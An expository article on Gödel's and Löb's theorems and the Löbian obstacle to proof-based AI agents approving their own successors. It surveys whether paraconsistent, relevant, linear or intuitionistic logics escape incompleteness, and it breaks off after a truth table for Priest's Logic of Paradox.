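# Can a Weaker Logic Let an AI Agent Verify Itself? Gödel's Limits and Non-Classical Reasoners

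## What Gödel and Löb prove about a reasoner that checks itself

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, limit what a formal system of reasoning can prove once it contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The second theorem shows that if such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends this limit to individual statements. The system can prove "if A has a proof in this system, then A" only when it can already prove A, so a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

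The theorems matter to artificial intelligence when an agent considers rewriting itself. Suppose an AI agent acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that reasons as it does. To approve the successor, it would have to prove that proofs in its own system can be relied on. Several schools of logicians hold that the theorems' limits on such proofs come from classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, or from the amount of arithmetic the theorems assume, and that a weaker system would avoid them. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the theorems assume and where their proofs use each assumption.

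### Theories and the rules they reason by

A formal theory consists of a language, a set of axioms and rules of inference, all specified precisely enough that a computer could check whether a given text is a proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual example. Its language covers the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, and its axioms include induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is far stronger and is enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

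A theory is *negation-consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, *non-trivial* if there is at least one sentence it doesn't prove, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. In classical logic the first two properties are equivalent because of *explosion*, the rule that a contradiction entails every sentence. From A, infer "A or B" for any B, then use "not A" to rule out A, which leaves B. A hospital file that lists a patient both as allergic to penicillin and as not allergic to it would therefore entail that the hospital is on the moon. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* treats only consistent systems as interesting. Paraconsistent logics reject explosion, so a theory that uses one can contain a contradiction and still be non-trivial, with most sentences left unproved.

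*Contraction* is the rule that a premise used twice in a derivation need be assumed only once. The rule seems harmless for facts, since someone who knows that the shop shuts at six can use that fact as often as they like. But it fails for coins, because two one-euro coins may buy a coffee when one would not. Some logics treat premises more like coins. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2018), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, point to Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic as a system without contraction, and note that relevant logics keep it.

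Relevant logics and classical logic treat the word "if" differently. In classical logic, "if A then B" is a *material implication*, which means "not A, or B" and so is true whenever A is false. For a light switch that nobody ever presses, the sentence "if someone presses this switch, the bridge in the next town will collapse" is therefore true as a material implication. It is not true as a *relevant* implication, which requires a connection between A and B, because nothing connects the switch with the bridge.

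### How a theory of numbers comes to be about proofs

PA is a theory of numbers, so Gödel needed a way to express facts about proofs as facts about numbers. He gave each symbol a number and combined these into a single number, or code, for each formula and each sequence of formulas. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, which arithmetic can express with a formula, Proof(x, y), that holds exactly when y is the code of a proof of the formula with code x. The sentence "some number is the code of a proof of φ" is the provability statement for φ, and logicians write it □φ.

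The box comes from modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". The modal study of provability became its own subject in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, part of the subject's philosophical appeal is that provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has an unambiguous meaning, unlike necessity and knowledge.

Coding also makes self-reference possible. The diagonal lemma states that for any property of sentences that the theory can express, there is a sentence ψ for which the theory proves "ψ if and only if ψ's code has that property". The construction resembles a computer program that prints its own source code. ψ is an ordinary, though very long, statement about numbers, and constructing it involves no paradox.

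### The two incompleteness theorems

Gödel's first theorem, as Rosser improved it in 1936, applies to any consistent theory T whose axioms a computer can list and which can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. It states that T's language contains a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes.

Gödel's own proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent in T to "G has no proof in T". If T proved G, a computer could produce the proof, and T could verify the calculation and so prove □G. But T would also prove the negation of □G, because G is equivalent to it. So a consistent T does not prove G. Consistency alone does not stop T from proving "not G", which would mean proving that a proof of G exists when none does. Gödel ruled that out with an assumption stronger than consistency.

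J. Barkley Rosser replaced that assumption with plain consistency by changing the sentence. His sentence R is equivalent in T to "for any proof of R there is a proof of not-R with a smaller code". Suppose T is consistent. If T proves R, and the proof has code n, then T also proves that some number below n codes a proof of not-R. But T can check the finitely many numbers below n and prove that none does, which is a contradiction. If instead T proves not-R, and the proof has code n, then T also proves that R has a proof whose code is at most n, and the same finite check refutes this.

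Let T be as before, with enough arithmetic for its provability predicate to satisfy the three conditions below. By Gödel's second theorem, if T is consistent, then T does not prove the sentence "0 = 1 has no proof in T".

The idea, as Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, describes it, is to carry out the first theorem inside T. The argument that a consistent T does not prove G is itself elementary, so T can formalise it and prove "if T is consistent, then G". If T could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, and then it would be inconsistent. Gödel only sketched this. He promised the details in a later publication that never came, and as Beklemishev and Shamkanov recount, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays supplied the first full proof in a monograph. They organised it around a short list of properties of the provability predicate. Löb later put the list into its modern form,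 the *derivability conditions*. For all sentences φ and χ:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

The three conditions require very different amounts of arithmetic. D1 holds because a proof is a finite object, so if one exists, T can verify it by calculation. For D2, given a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ, write one after the other and add χ at the end. As Salehi (2017), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, points out, T can prove that this works if it can prove that any two strings have a concatenation, which a sufficiently weak arithmetic may be unable to do. D3 takes the most work to prove, and textbooks often omit the details. It amounts to T proving D1 about itself. The usual proofs show more generally that whenever a computation could confirm that a number of some kind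 exists, T proves that if such a number exists, then T proves that it does.

### Löb's theorem, step by step

*Löb's theorem.* Let T be a theory with the diagonal lemma and the conditions D1 to D3. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The theorem needs no assumption that T is consistent. Its proof begins with a sentence ψ, which the diagonal lemma provides, such that T proves

(F) ψ if and only if (□ψ → φ).

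H denotes the theorem's hypothesis, that T proves □φ → φ. Each line below is a theorem of T. "Chaining" is the inference from A → B and B → C to A → C.

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). *One direction of F.*
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). *From 1 by D1.*
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). *From 2 by D2 and modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B).*
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). *From 3 by D2 and chaining.*
5. □ψ → □□ψ. *D3.*
6. □ψ → (□ψ → □φ). *From 4 and 5, by changing the order of the premises and chaining.*
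7. □ψ → □φ. *From 6 by contraction.*
8. □ψ → φ. *From 7 and H by chaining.*
9. ψ. *From 8 and the other direction of F by modus ponens.*
10. □ψ. *From 9 by D1.*
11. φ. *From 8 and 10 by modus ponens.*

The proof uses the premise □ψ twice between steps 4 and 7, once to derive □(□ψ → φ) and once, through D3, to derive □□ψ. Deriving □φ requires both results. Step 7 merges the two uses of □ψ into one, which is contraction. Salehi's version of the proof, like most textbooks, combines steps 6 and 7 into a single line that cites a classical tautology, which makes the contraction easy to overlook. Beklemishev and Shamkanov make it explicit and observe that the argument needs contraction only for sentences that begin with a box.

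None of the eleven steps uses explosion or negation. They use only implication, which need not be material. A logician who gives up explosion but keeps the other rules therefore has no step to reject, and must either dispute one of the derivability conditions or accept the theorem and argue about what follows from it.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The hypothesis H becomes □⊥ → ⊥. In classical logic "A → ⊥" is the same as "not A", so H now means that ⊥ has no proof in T. This is the standard formal statement that T is consistent, though there are others, and some behave differently. By Löb's theorem, if T proves H, then T proves ⊥, so a consistent T does not prove its own consistency. This argument can be carried out within T, so, as Salehi shows, T proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove that T is consistent".

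Conversely, the second theorem implies Löb's, but the argument relies much more on classical logic. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T. The enlarged theory proves "not □φ", meaning that T has no proof of φ, and this amounts to the enlarged theory's own consistency. By the second theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ. Someone who rejects classical negation can refuse this argument, but they still have to deal with the eleven steps.

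Leon Henkin had asked whether T proves a sentence H′ if T proves that H′ is equivalent to its own provability. T then proves □H′ → H′, so by Löb's theorem it also proves H′, even though the equivalence alone seems to allow H′ to be either true or false. More generally, a theory can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ" only for a φ that it also proves, although this implication seems like the least that anyone who relies on the theory should accept.

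### The Löbian obstacle

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, studied the consequence for AI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, models self-modification with *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a tile on a floor. MIRI's announcement of the draft, *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), explains that the most straightforward way to construct such an agent runs into a Gödelian difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle.

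A bare version goes as follows. An agent reasons in a theory T and performs an action b only if it has found a proof in T of the sentence Safe(b). It now considers switching on a successor that uses the same T and the same policy. Switching on the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that it is safe, which here means a proof that whatever the successor does will be safe. The agent can read the successor's code, and from the code it can prove:

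"If the successor does b, then □Safe(b)."

What it wants is:

"If the successor does b, then Safe(b)."

To approve its successor, the agent needs to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) in T for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication for a given b only if T already proves Safe(b). So T could prove it for all these actions only if T proved every one of them safe, including the disastrous ones, and requiring a proof of safety would then give no protection.

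The obstacle concerns proofs that the agent has not seen. If the successor handed over a finished proof of Safe(b), the agent could check it and conclude Safe(b) directly, without a general principle about T. But an agent usually builds a successor to handle situations and find arguments that the agent has not gone through in advance. If the agent had to check each of the successor's proofs before the successor acted, the successor could never act without the agent.

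Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work out the argument for a more detailed agent. The agent has a fallback policy, which can be as cautious as "do nothing", and a clever component, the suggester, that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action with a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy.

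The designers can justify this agent by arguing that it either does what the fallback would have done or has a proof in T that it is doing at least as well, and that what T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares ask whether the agent can use the same argument to approve a successor with the same architecture. They grant it the facts it needs about the world, namely that the new action installs the successor and that the successor's fallback is no worse than the present one. T can prove from the source code that the successor will either fall back or act on a proof. The remaining premise is that what T proves is true. The designers could assume this because they were reasoning outside T, but the agent would have to prove it in T.

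If T is ZFC, which most mathematicians believe is consistent, it has no such proof, so the agent cannot approve the rewrite by this argument, however innocuous. Adding the missing principle as an axiom would make the agent's theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares note that a theory extending ZFC with exactly this axiom about itself exists. But when φ is 0 = 1, the axiom states the theory's own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem no consistent theory of this kind can prove. In the agent's case, it would prove by Löb's theorem that every possible action is at least as good as the one its new fallback recommends, which makes the fallback the worst policy available.

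Fallenstein and Soares also show how too much trust goes wrong, in what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press now, or leave itself unchanged and decide again at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, so no self ever presses the button. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the paradox because the obstacle to trusting itself also keeps it from proving that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. The obstacle therefore protects the agent as well as limiting it, and a proposed repair has to give the agent enough trust to build successors but not so much that it puts things off for ever.

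It is less clear how far these results apply to agents that do not work by proof. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is an unrealistic way to reason about the physical world. They defend the model because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and a system that needed very high confidence in a property of its next version would probably use it. They add that a probabilistic system due to Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) agrees that Löb's theorem put serious obstacles in the way of proof-based tiling, and sketches some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. The obstacle is a theorem only about agents that act on proofs, but the procrastination paradox makes the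 analogy to other agents much more worrying.

### Consistency, truth and trust

A designer who asks for an AI that can "verify itself" might mean an agent that never contradicts itself, one whose conclusions are all true, or one that can justify handing control to a successor. A construction can provide one of these guarantees without the others.

Freedom from contradiction is the weakest guarantee, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. If PA is consistent, then by the second theorem it does not prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. The resulting theory is consistent but unsound, because the added axiom is false. An agent that reasoned in it would never contradict itself, but it would be confident that a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA exists.

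Consistency does, however, guarantee the truth of some theorems. Consider a safety claim of the form "at no time step does the program write outside its own memory", where a computer can check each step. If the claim were false, some step would be a counterexample, and a theory that includes elementary arithmetic could verify it by calculation. If the theory had also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent. So a consistent theory of this kind proves only true claims of this form. Consistency does not give the same guarantee for claims that something will eventually happen, such as "the program halts". The false axiom in the example above is a claim of this second kind, because it says that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually succeed.

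A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, whether or not it can prove this about itself. PA is sound if its axioms are true of the natural numbers, as nearly all mathematicians believe. The agent in the Löbian obstacle lacks a proof, in its own theory, that its successor's conclusions are true. A sound theory can lack such a proof, while an inconsistent classical theory proves that all its conclusions are true because it proves everything. So an agent's ability to prove that its own conclusions are true is not, by itself, evidence that they are. Human designers who endorse an agent from the outside are in a better position only if they have grounds for trusting its theory that do not come from the theory itself.

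### What a designer can weaken

Each way of escaping Löb's theorem has to remove something that the eleven steps use. Beklemishev and Shamkanov list several directions that logicians have explored, among them weaker axioms of arithmetic, weaker demands on the provability predicate and weaker logics. For an agent, the choices come down to these:

- **The logic.** Without contraction, step 7 fails, at least if the rule goes for boxed sentences too. Giving up explosion leaves every step standing, and so does replacing material by relevant implication, as long as the fixed point and the derivability conditions still hold for the new implication.
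- **The arithmetic.** A theory that cannot prove, for instance, that any two strings have a concatenation may lose D2, and with it steps 3 and 4. A theory may also be too weak for D3, which is step 5.
- **The agent's principles about itself.** Here T keeps its logic and its arithmetic, and the agent stops asking for □φ → φ in full generality. It might ask for the principle only for some sentences, or only for a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own.

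## The view that the limits come from computation and survive a change of logic

The reasoners these theorems describe are also programs, so the limits on programs apply to them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually halts, and his proof doesn't depend on any particular system of logic. If incompleteness has the same source, giving up explosion or contraction cannot remove it. The best evidence for this view comes from proofs of Gödel's first theorem by Stephen Kleene and Raymond Smullyan, which treat a formal system as little more than a machine for printing sentences.

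A set is *listable* (technically, recursively enumerable) if some program prints all its members and nothing else, perhaps without ever finishing. It is *decidable* if some program can take any candidate and correctly answer, in finitely many steps, whether it belongs to the set. The theorems of PA are listable, because a computer can go through all possible texts and check which ones are proofs. That doesn't by itself make them decidable, because a sentence that hasn't appeared on the list yet may still appear later.

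### Incompleteness without connectives

Beklemishev and Shamkanov state a version of the theorem that assumes almost no logic. Their systems consist of a set of sentences, including an axiom ⊤ and a contradiction ⊥, and a relation x ≤ y, which means that y is derivable from x. There is no "and", "not" or "if". Every sentence must be derivable from itself, and derivations must chain, so that x ≤ y and y ≤ z give x ≤ z. A sentence x is provable if ⊤ ≤ x and refutable if x ≤ ⊥. The system is consistent if ⊥ is not provable. If x were both provable and refutable, chaining alone would give ⊤ ≤ ⊥ and make ⊥ provable, so a consistent system has no such sentence.

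The system also has to express some facts about computation. Let A and B be two listable sets of numbers with no members in common. The system *separates* A and B if a program can assign to each number n a sentence σ(n) that is provable whenever n is in A and refutable whenever n is in B. For all other numbers, σ(n) may be provable, refutable or neither.

*Theorem.* Let S be a system with a listable derivability relation that separates every such pair of sets. Then every consistent extension of S is undecidable, and every listable consistent extension leaves some sentence neither provable nor refutable.

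Beklemishev and Shamkanov omit the proof, which is standard, and leave the second listability condition implicit. The theorem needs that condition. Without it, the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, which no program can list, would be a counterexample, because it is consistent and settles every question. Kirst and Peters give a full proof in *Gödel's Theorem Without Tears*, following Kleene. Their proof, given below, identifies each program with the number that codes its source text.

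1. Let A be the set of programs that halt and print 1 when run on their own source code, and B the set of those that halt and print 0. Both sets are listable, because a computer can run all programs side by side, a few more steps each round, and note the results. No program is in both.
2. Suppose a program s answers "yes" for every member of A and "no" for every member of B. On other inputs it may do anything, including run for ever. Write a program f that runs s on its input, then prints 0 if s answers "yes" and 1 if s answers "no". If s answers "yes" about f, then f prints 0 on its own code, so f is in B and s should have answered "no". If s answers "no", then f prints 1, so f is in A and s should have answered "yes". So s never answers about f.
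3. Let T be a consistent, listable extension of S. To classify a program p, search T's derivations until a proof or a refutation of σ(p) turns up, and answer "yes" or "no" accordingly. T contains all of S's derivations and never both proves and refutes σ(p), so this search is a program like s. By step 2 it never ends when p is f. So T neither proves nor refutes σ(f).
4. Suppose a program could decide which sentences T proves. Then another program could answer "yes" about p when T proves σ(p) and "no" otherwise. It would be right about A and B, and it would always answer, which step 2 rules out. This part works whether or not T is listable.

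Both conclusions require that T keeps the derivations of S and never both proves and refutes the same σ(p). Incompleteness, in step 3, also requires that T is listable, so that a program can search its derivations. The proof constructs no derivations inside T, so it never uses explosion (deriving an arbitrary sentence from a contradiction) or contraction (using a premise twice) there. A logician who gives up either rule therefore has no step inside T to reject.

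Step 2 uses an argument by contradiction, but the contradiction is about what programs print. To reject the argument, a critic would have to accept that a single run of a program can have 0 as its only output and also 1 as its only output. The argument doesn't need the law of excluded middle ("A or not A"). Kirst and Peters carry it out in a constructive theory that lacks this law, with an added axiom that all the functions in question are computable. They checked it with the Coq proof assistant, and the abstract part takes about 200 lines.

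Kleene's choice of sets also lets the proof assume less about the system. A more familiar proof encodes the halting problem and shows that a complete, listable system could solve it. As Kirst and Peters explain, that proof needs the system to be sound, because it assumes that a program really halts whenever the system proves that it does. Using A and B instead requires only consistency, and the result is as strong as Rosser's version of the first theorem.

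### How little logic arithmetic needs

Even if the theorem assumes no logical rules, it applies only to an arithmetic that separates A and B, and one with a weak enough logic might still fail to do so. *How Much Propositional Logic Suffices for Rosser's Essential Undecidability Theorem?* (Badia, Cintula and colleagues, 2020) shows how weak the logic can be before this becomes possible.

Badia and colleagues start from Raphael Robinson's theory R, which is much weaker than PA and unrelated to the relevant logic R. Its axioms state individual facts such as 2 + 3 = 5, 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 ≠ 3. For each number n, they also state that the numbers up to n are exactly 0, 1, …, n, and that every number is either at most n or at least n. R has no induction and no general laws such as x + y = y + x. They weaken it further to R~, which replaces addition with a relation A(x, y, z), read "x plus y is z", and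 does the same for multiplication. No axiom of R~ states that any two numbers have a sum, or that they have only one. For each n, R~ does have an axiom stating that x is at most n or it isn't, because the logic is too weak to prove this.

Badia and colleagues' logic, L₀, has the usual basic rules for "and" and "or", modus ponens, and a few extra rules chosen to make the proof work. They admit that it looks artificial. It has no contraction axiom, although a derivation may use an axiom of the theory any number of times. It also lacks a rule of explosion. "Not A" abbreviates "A implies ⊥", and ⊥ does not entail every sentence. Classical logic, intuitionistic logic and the fuzzy logic BL, in which truth comes in degrees, all extend L₀.

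The proof that R~ separates A and B reuses Rosser's idea of comparing which of two things happens first. Call a sentence Σ₁ if it asserts that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, as "this program halts" does. R~ proves every true Σ₁ sentence, because it can verify the calculation for that number. Let σ(n) be the Σ₁ sentence "n appears in A at some stage v and has not appeared in B at or before stage v". If n is in A, σ(n) is true, so R~ proves it.

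Suppose n is in B and turns up there at stage m. R~ then has to refute σ(n). Any stage v is either at most m or at least m. If v is at most m, it is one of finitely many numbers, and R~ can prove for each of them that n does not turn up in A at that stage. If v is at least m, n has already turned up in B by stage v. In both cases, v is not a stage of the kind σ(n) describes.

So R~ is *essentially undecidable* in L₀, which means that it is consistent and no consistent theory that extends it is decidable. The result also holds for every logic that extends L₀, as long as the theory never proves both a Σ₁ sentence and its negation. Earlier results for particular logics, including Petr Hájek's for BL, follow from a single theorem about a much weaker logic.

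However, the theorem covers fewer non-classical logics than the absence of explosion suggests, because L₀ has a *weakening* rule, which allows us to infer "if A then B" from B, for any A. From a contradiction, modus ponens gives ⊥, and weakening then gives "A implies ⊥", which is "not A", for every A. A contradiction in L₀ therefore refutes everything, even though it doesn't prove everything, and few paraconsistent logicians would want that.

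Relevant logicians reject weakening because it allows an implication between sentences that may be unrelated. When v is at least m, the proof needs weakening to get from the fact that n turned up at stage m to the implication "if m is at most v, then n turned up at stage m". So relevant logics do not extend L₀, and the theorem does not apply to relevant arithmetic. The general four-step argument still applies, but only if relevant arithmetic separates A and B in some other way.

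### Intuitionistic arithmetic

Intuitionistic logic gives up the law of excluded middle and keeps both explosion and contraction. Heyting arithmetic (HA), which combines the axioms of PA with intuitionistic logic, is just as incomplete as PA. An intuitionist who can neither prove nor refute a sentence G doesn't have to claim that "G or not G" is true, but this doesn't avoid the incompleteness theorem, which is about provability rather than truth. As Badia and colleagues note, logicians have known since Kleene's 1952 textbook that the undecidability results for Robinson's Q, a small fragment of PA, hold intuitionistically. Kirst and Peters prove incompleteness for every consistent, listable theory that extends Q, in classical and intuitionistic logic at once.

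So little changes because PA can be translated into HA, as Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen showed independently in 1933. The translation replaces each "A or B" with "not both not-A and not-B", and each "there is an x such that A" with "not every x is such that not-A". PA proves a sentence exactly when HA proves its translation. A program that could decide whether HA proves a sentence could therefore also decide whether PA does, by translating the sentence first. The translation also leaves 0 = 1 unchanged, so if PA is inconsistent, HA is too.

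The second theorem carries over in the same way. Suppose HA proved its own consistency. PA proves everything that HA does, so PA would prove that HA is consistent. PA can also verify the translation, so it proves "if HA is consistent, then PA is consistent". PA would then prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

### Weaker logics can be harder to decide

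Weakening a logic can make it harder for a program to decide what the logic proves. This happens even with *propositional* logics, which have connectives but no numbers and no "for all". Classical propositional logic is decidable, because a program can check any formula by filling in a truth table. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1984 that the relevant logic R, which is weaker, is undecidable.

*Undecidability in Relevant Logic* (Knudstorp 2026) gives a new proof that applies to much weaker systems. It uses Wang tiles, which are squares with coloured edges. The tiling problem asks whether copies of a finite set of tile designs can cover the whole plane, without being rotated, so that the colours match wherever two tiles meet. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no program solves this problem for every set of designs.

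For each set of designs, Knudstorp constructs a formula that the logic fails to prove exactly when the tiles can cover the plane. To turn a tiling into a model where the formula fails, he uses the finite sets of natural numbers and lets a set with m even and n odd members represent the square at (m, n). Adding a new even number moves one square right, and adding a new odd number moves one up. Conversely, he shows that any model where the formula fails contains correctly tiled triangles of every finite size. A program that could decide the logic could therefore solve the tiling problem.

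The weakest logic that Knudstorp covers, TWJ⁺, has no contraction axiom and no negation, so explosion cannot be stated in it. Yet if ZFC is consistent, there is a formula that ZFC cannot prove to be underivable from TWJ⁺'s dozen or so simple axioms and rules. The formula is built from a set of tiles that covers the plane exactly when a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC never halts, and TWJ⁺ proves it if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

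Weakening a logic can also make it decidable, though. Removing one more axiom from TWJ⁺, the one that chains "A implies B" and "B implies C" together, gives TW⁺, which is decidable. The fragment of R with only "if" and "and" is decidable too, but adding "or" makes it undecidable.

Linear logic, in which premises are normally used up, shows how such a logic can encode computation. A Minsky machine is a simple computer that adds to and subtracts from a few counters. Premises that disappear on use model the counters well, and the operator "!" marks a premise as reusable, so that the machine can follow the same instruction many times. Larchey-Wendling's *The logic of Bunched Implications is undecidable, mechanized in Rocq* describes how earlier work used this encoding to prove a small intuitionistic fragment of linear logic undecidable. Without "!", the corresponding multiplicative fragment is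 decidable.

The logic of bunched implications (BI), which Peter O'Hearn and David Pym introduced in 1999, combines that decidable fragment with intuitionistic propositional logic, which is also decidable. For more than twenty years most specialists expected BI to be decidable, and three published papers claimed to prove it. *The logic of bunched implications is undecidable* (Galatos, Jipsen and colleagues, 2026) proves the opposite with Wang tiles and identifies the gaps in all three papers, one of which Galatos and Jipsen wrote. Two of the three tried to limit how complex the premises can become during proof search. BI allows contraction for one of its two ways of combining premises, and repeated contraction can make the premises grow without limit. Given this history, Larchey-Wendling used the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq) to check a modified version of a second proof from the 2026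 paper.

One result in Galatos and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the computational view. They describe a family of algebras whose logic is decidable, and show that it becomes undecidable when they add a negation that obeys explosion, the rule that "A and not A" entails everything. So a change of logic can make a system without arithmetic decidable or undecidable. Once a system can separate listable sets, the choice of logic no longer affects decidability unless the system is inconsistent.

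### Programs that check programs

An agent that verifies programs is itself a program, so Turing's theorem applies to it whatever logic it uses. The same limit holds for safety. Call a program safe if it never performs some forbidden action, such as writing outside its own memory. Given any program p, one can write a new program that simulates p without performing the forbidden action, then performs it if p halts. The new program is safe exactly when p runs for ever, so a program that decided safety for all programs would also decide halting. Henry Rice generalised this in 1953. He showed that no program can decide in every case whether a program has a given property, if the property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't. His theorem doesn't apply to properties of the source text, such as having fewer than a thousand lines.

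An agent might instead approve only programs that it can prove safe, and reject or ignore the rest. Suppose its checker V never approves an unsafe program. Now let q be a program that runs V on q's own source code, performs the forbidden action if V approves, and otherwise does nothing. If V approved q, q would be unsafe, contrary to the assumption. So V never approves q, and q is therefore safe. Kirst and Peters prove the matching result for halting: for every program that tries to decide the halting problem and never gives a wrong answer, they construct an input on which it never answers. The construction of q is the same whether V searches for proofs in classical, relevant or linear logic, or uses no logic.

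This limit is much weaker than it may sound. Nobody needs to run q, and an agent that designs its own successor can choose a program that is easy to verify. Undecidability never rules out correct answers about a finite number of programs. As Knudstorp points out in a different context, for any finite set of yes-or-no questions there is a program with the right answers written into it. The agent still needs a proof, or some other good evidence, to know which program that is.

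Software engineers already work under this limit. BI is closely related to separation logic, which divides a computer's memory into parts that do not overlap, so that a proof about one part can ignore the others. Separation logic commonly uses the version of BI with classical connectives, which has been known to be undecidable since 2010. Even so, Infer, a tool at Meta that Galatos and colleagues cite, uses separation logic to look for memory leaks and similar bugs in millions of lines of code.

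The Löbian obstacle arises even for a single successor whose source code the agent has read, so it is a different problem from the undecidability of safety in general. That undecidability neither causes the obstacle nor makes it worse.

### What an escape would require

The four-step proof assumes that the system never both proves and refutes the same σ(p), so it need not apply to a reasoner that tolerates contradictions, and some inconsistent arithmetics are decidable. But if a decidable theory extends one that separates A and B, then by step 4 it must both prove and refute σ(p) for some program p in B. With σ defined as in the proof for R~, this means that for some program that halts and prints 0, the theory proves both that it prints 1 and that it doesn't. The theory must therefore contradict itself about the output of a program that anyone could run, not just about infinite sets or the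 word "true".

A theory can also escape by being too weak to separate the two sets. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of addition without multiplication is consistent, complete and decidable. The theory R~ can carry out individual additions and multiplications and check all the numbers up to a given bound, and this is enough to make it undecidable, even in a logic as weak as L₀.

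Neither escape bears directly on the second theorem. The proof's unprovable sentence, σ(f), is about the output of a contrived program, and the proof does not connect it with the consistency of T. Kirst and Peters acknowledge that Kleene's method, unlike Gödel's, is not a step towards proving the second theorem. Beklemishev and Shamkanov say that the two theorems differ in nature and scope, since the first belongs to the theory of computation, while the second depends on how a system's provability predicate behaves, and there contraction does play a part. A system could therefore be incomplete and undecidable and still prove its own consistency.

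## The view that a reasoner should tolerate contradictions

Gödel's theorems apply only to consistent systems. The logician Graham Priest argues that no consistent system can capture how mathematicians reason, because they can prove that their own methods of proof lead only to truths. If he is right, a formal system that captured their reasoning would have to contain contradictions. It would then need a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

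A more modest case for such a logic doesn't require any contradiction to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives the example of a computer that stores information from many sources, some of them mistaken. Its operators can never be sure they have removed every contradiction, because no algorithm detects them all. In a logic with explosion, a single hidden contradiction would support any answer to any query. Priest goes further and holds that some contradictions are true, a position known as *dialetheism*.

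### Priest's argument from informal proof

Priest uses the term *naive proof* for the ordinary deductive argument by which mathematicians establish that a claim is true. Naive proofs start from claims that mathematicians accept without proof, such as "every number has a successor". Mathematicians write them in ordinary language, but most believe that they could formalise them if they had to. Let T be a theory that formalises them all. Berto (2009), in *The Gödel Paradox and Wittgenstein's Reasons*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

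1. T contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's first theorem, and a program could check whether a text is a proof in T.
2. So if T is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, which is equivalent to "G has no proof in T".
3. But mathematicians can show that G is true. Whatever T proves is true, so if T proved G, then G would be true and T would not prove it. Therefore T does not prove G, and so G is true.
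4. Step 3 is itself a naive proof, and T contains all naive proofs. So T proves G after all, and T is inconsistent.

Priest gives two reasons for the claim in step 1 that a program could check naive proofs. First, a proof is supposed to settle a question, and it couldn't do that if people had no reliable way to recognise it as a proof. Second, people learn arithmetic from a limited set of procedures for counting and adding. Priest argues that they would need a kind of sixth sense to know any arithmetical truth that such procedures didn't determine.

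Step 3 relies on T proving its own soundness. *A Note on Gödel, Priest and Naïve Proof* (Carrara and Martino, 2020) quotes the two principles that Priest uses. The first is that T proves "if A has a proof, then A" for every sentence A. The second is the derivability condition D1, which says that if T proves A, then T proves that A has a proof. Priest considers the first principle analytic, or true because of what "proof" means.

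However, Löb's theorem implies that a theory that proves the first principle for every sentence proves every sentence, even without explosion. Priest's logic avoids this result only because it also lacks modus ponens for material implication.

### The Logic of Paradox

Priest published his Logic of Paradox (LP) in 1979. A sentence in LP is true only (t), false only (f) or both (b). "Not A" is true when A is false, and false when A is true. "A or B" is true when at least one of the two is true, and false when both are false. An inference is valid if its conclusion is t or b whenever each of its premises is t or b.

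| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | not A, or B (material "if A then B") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

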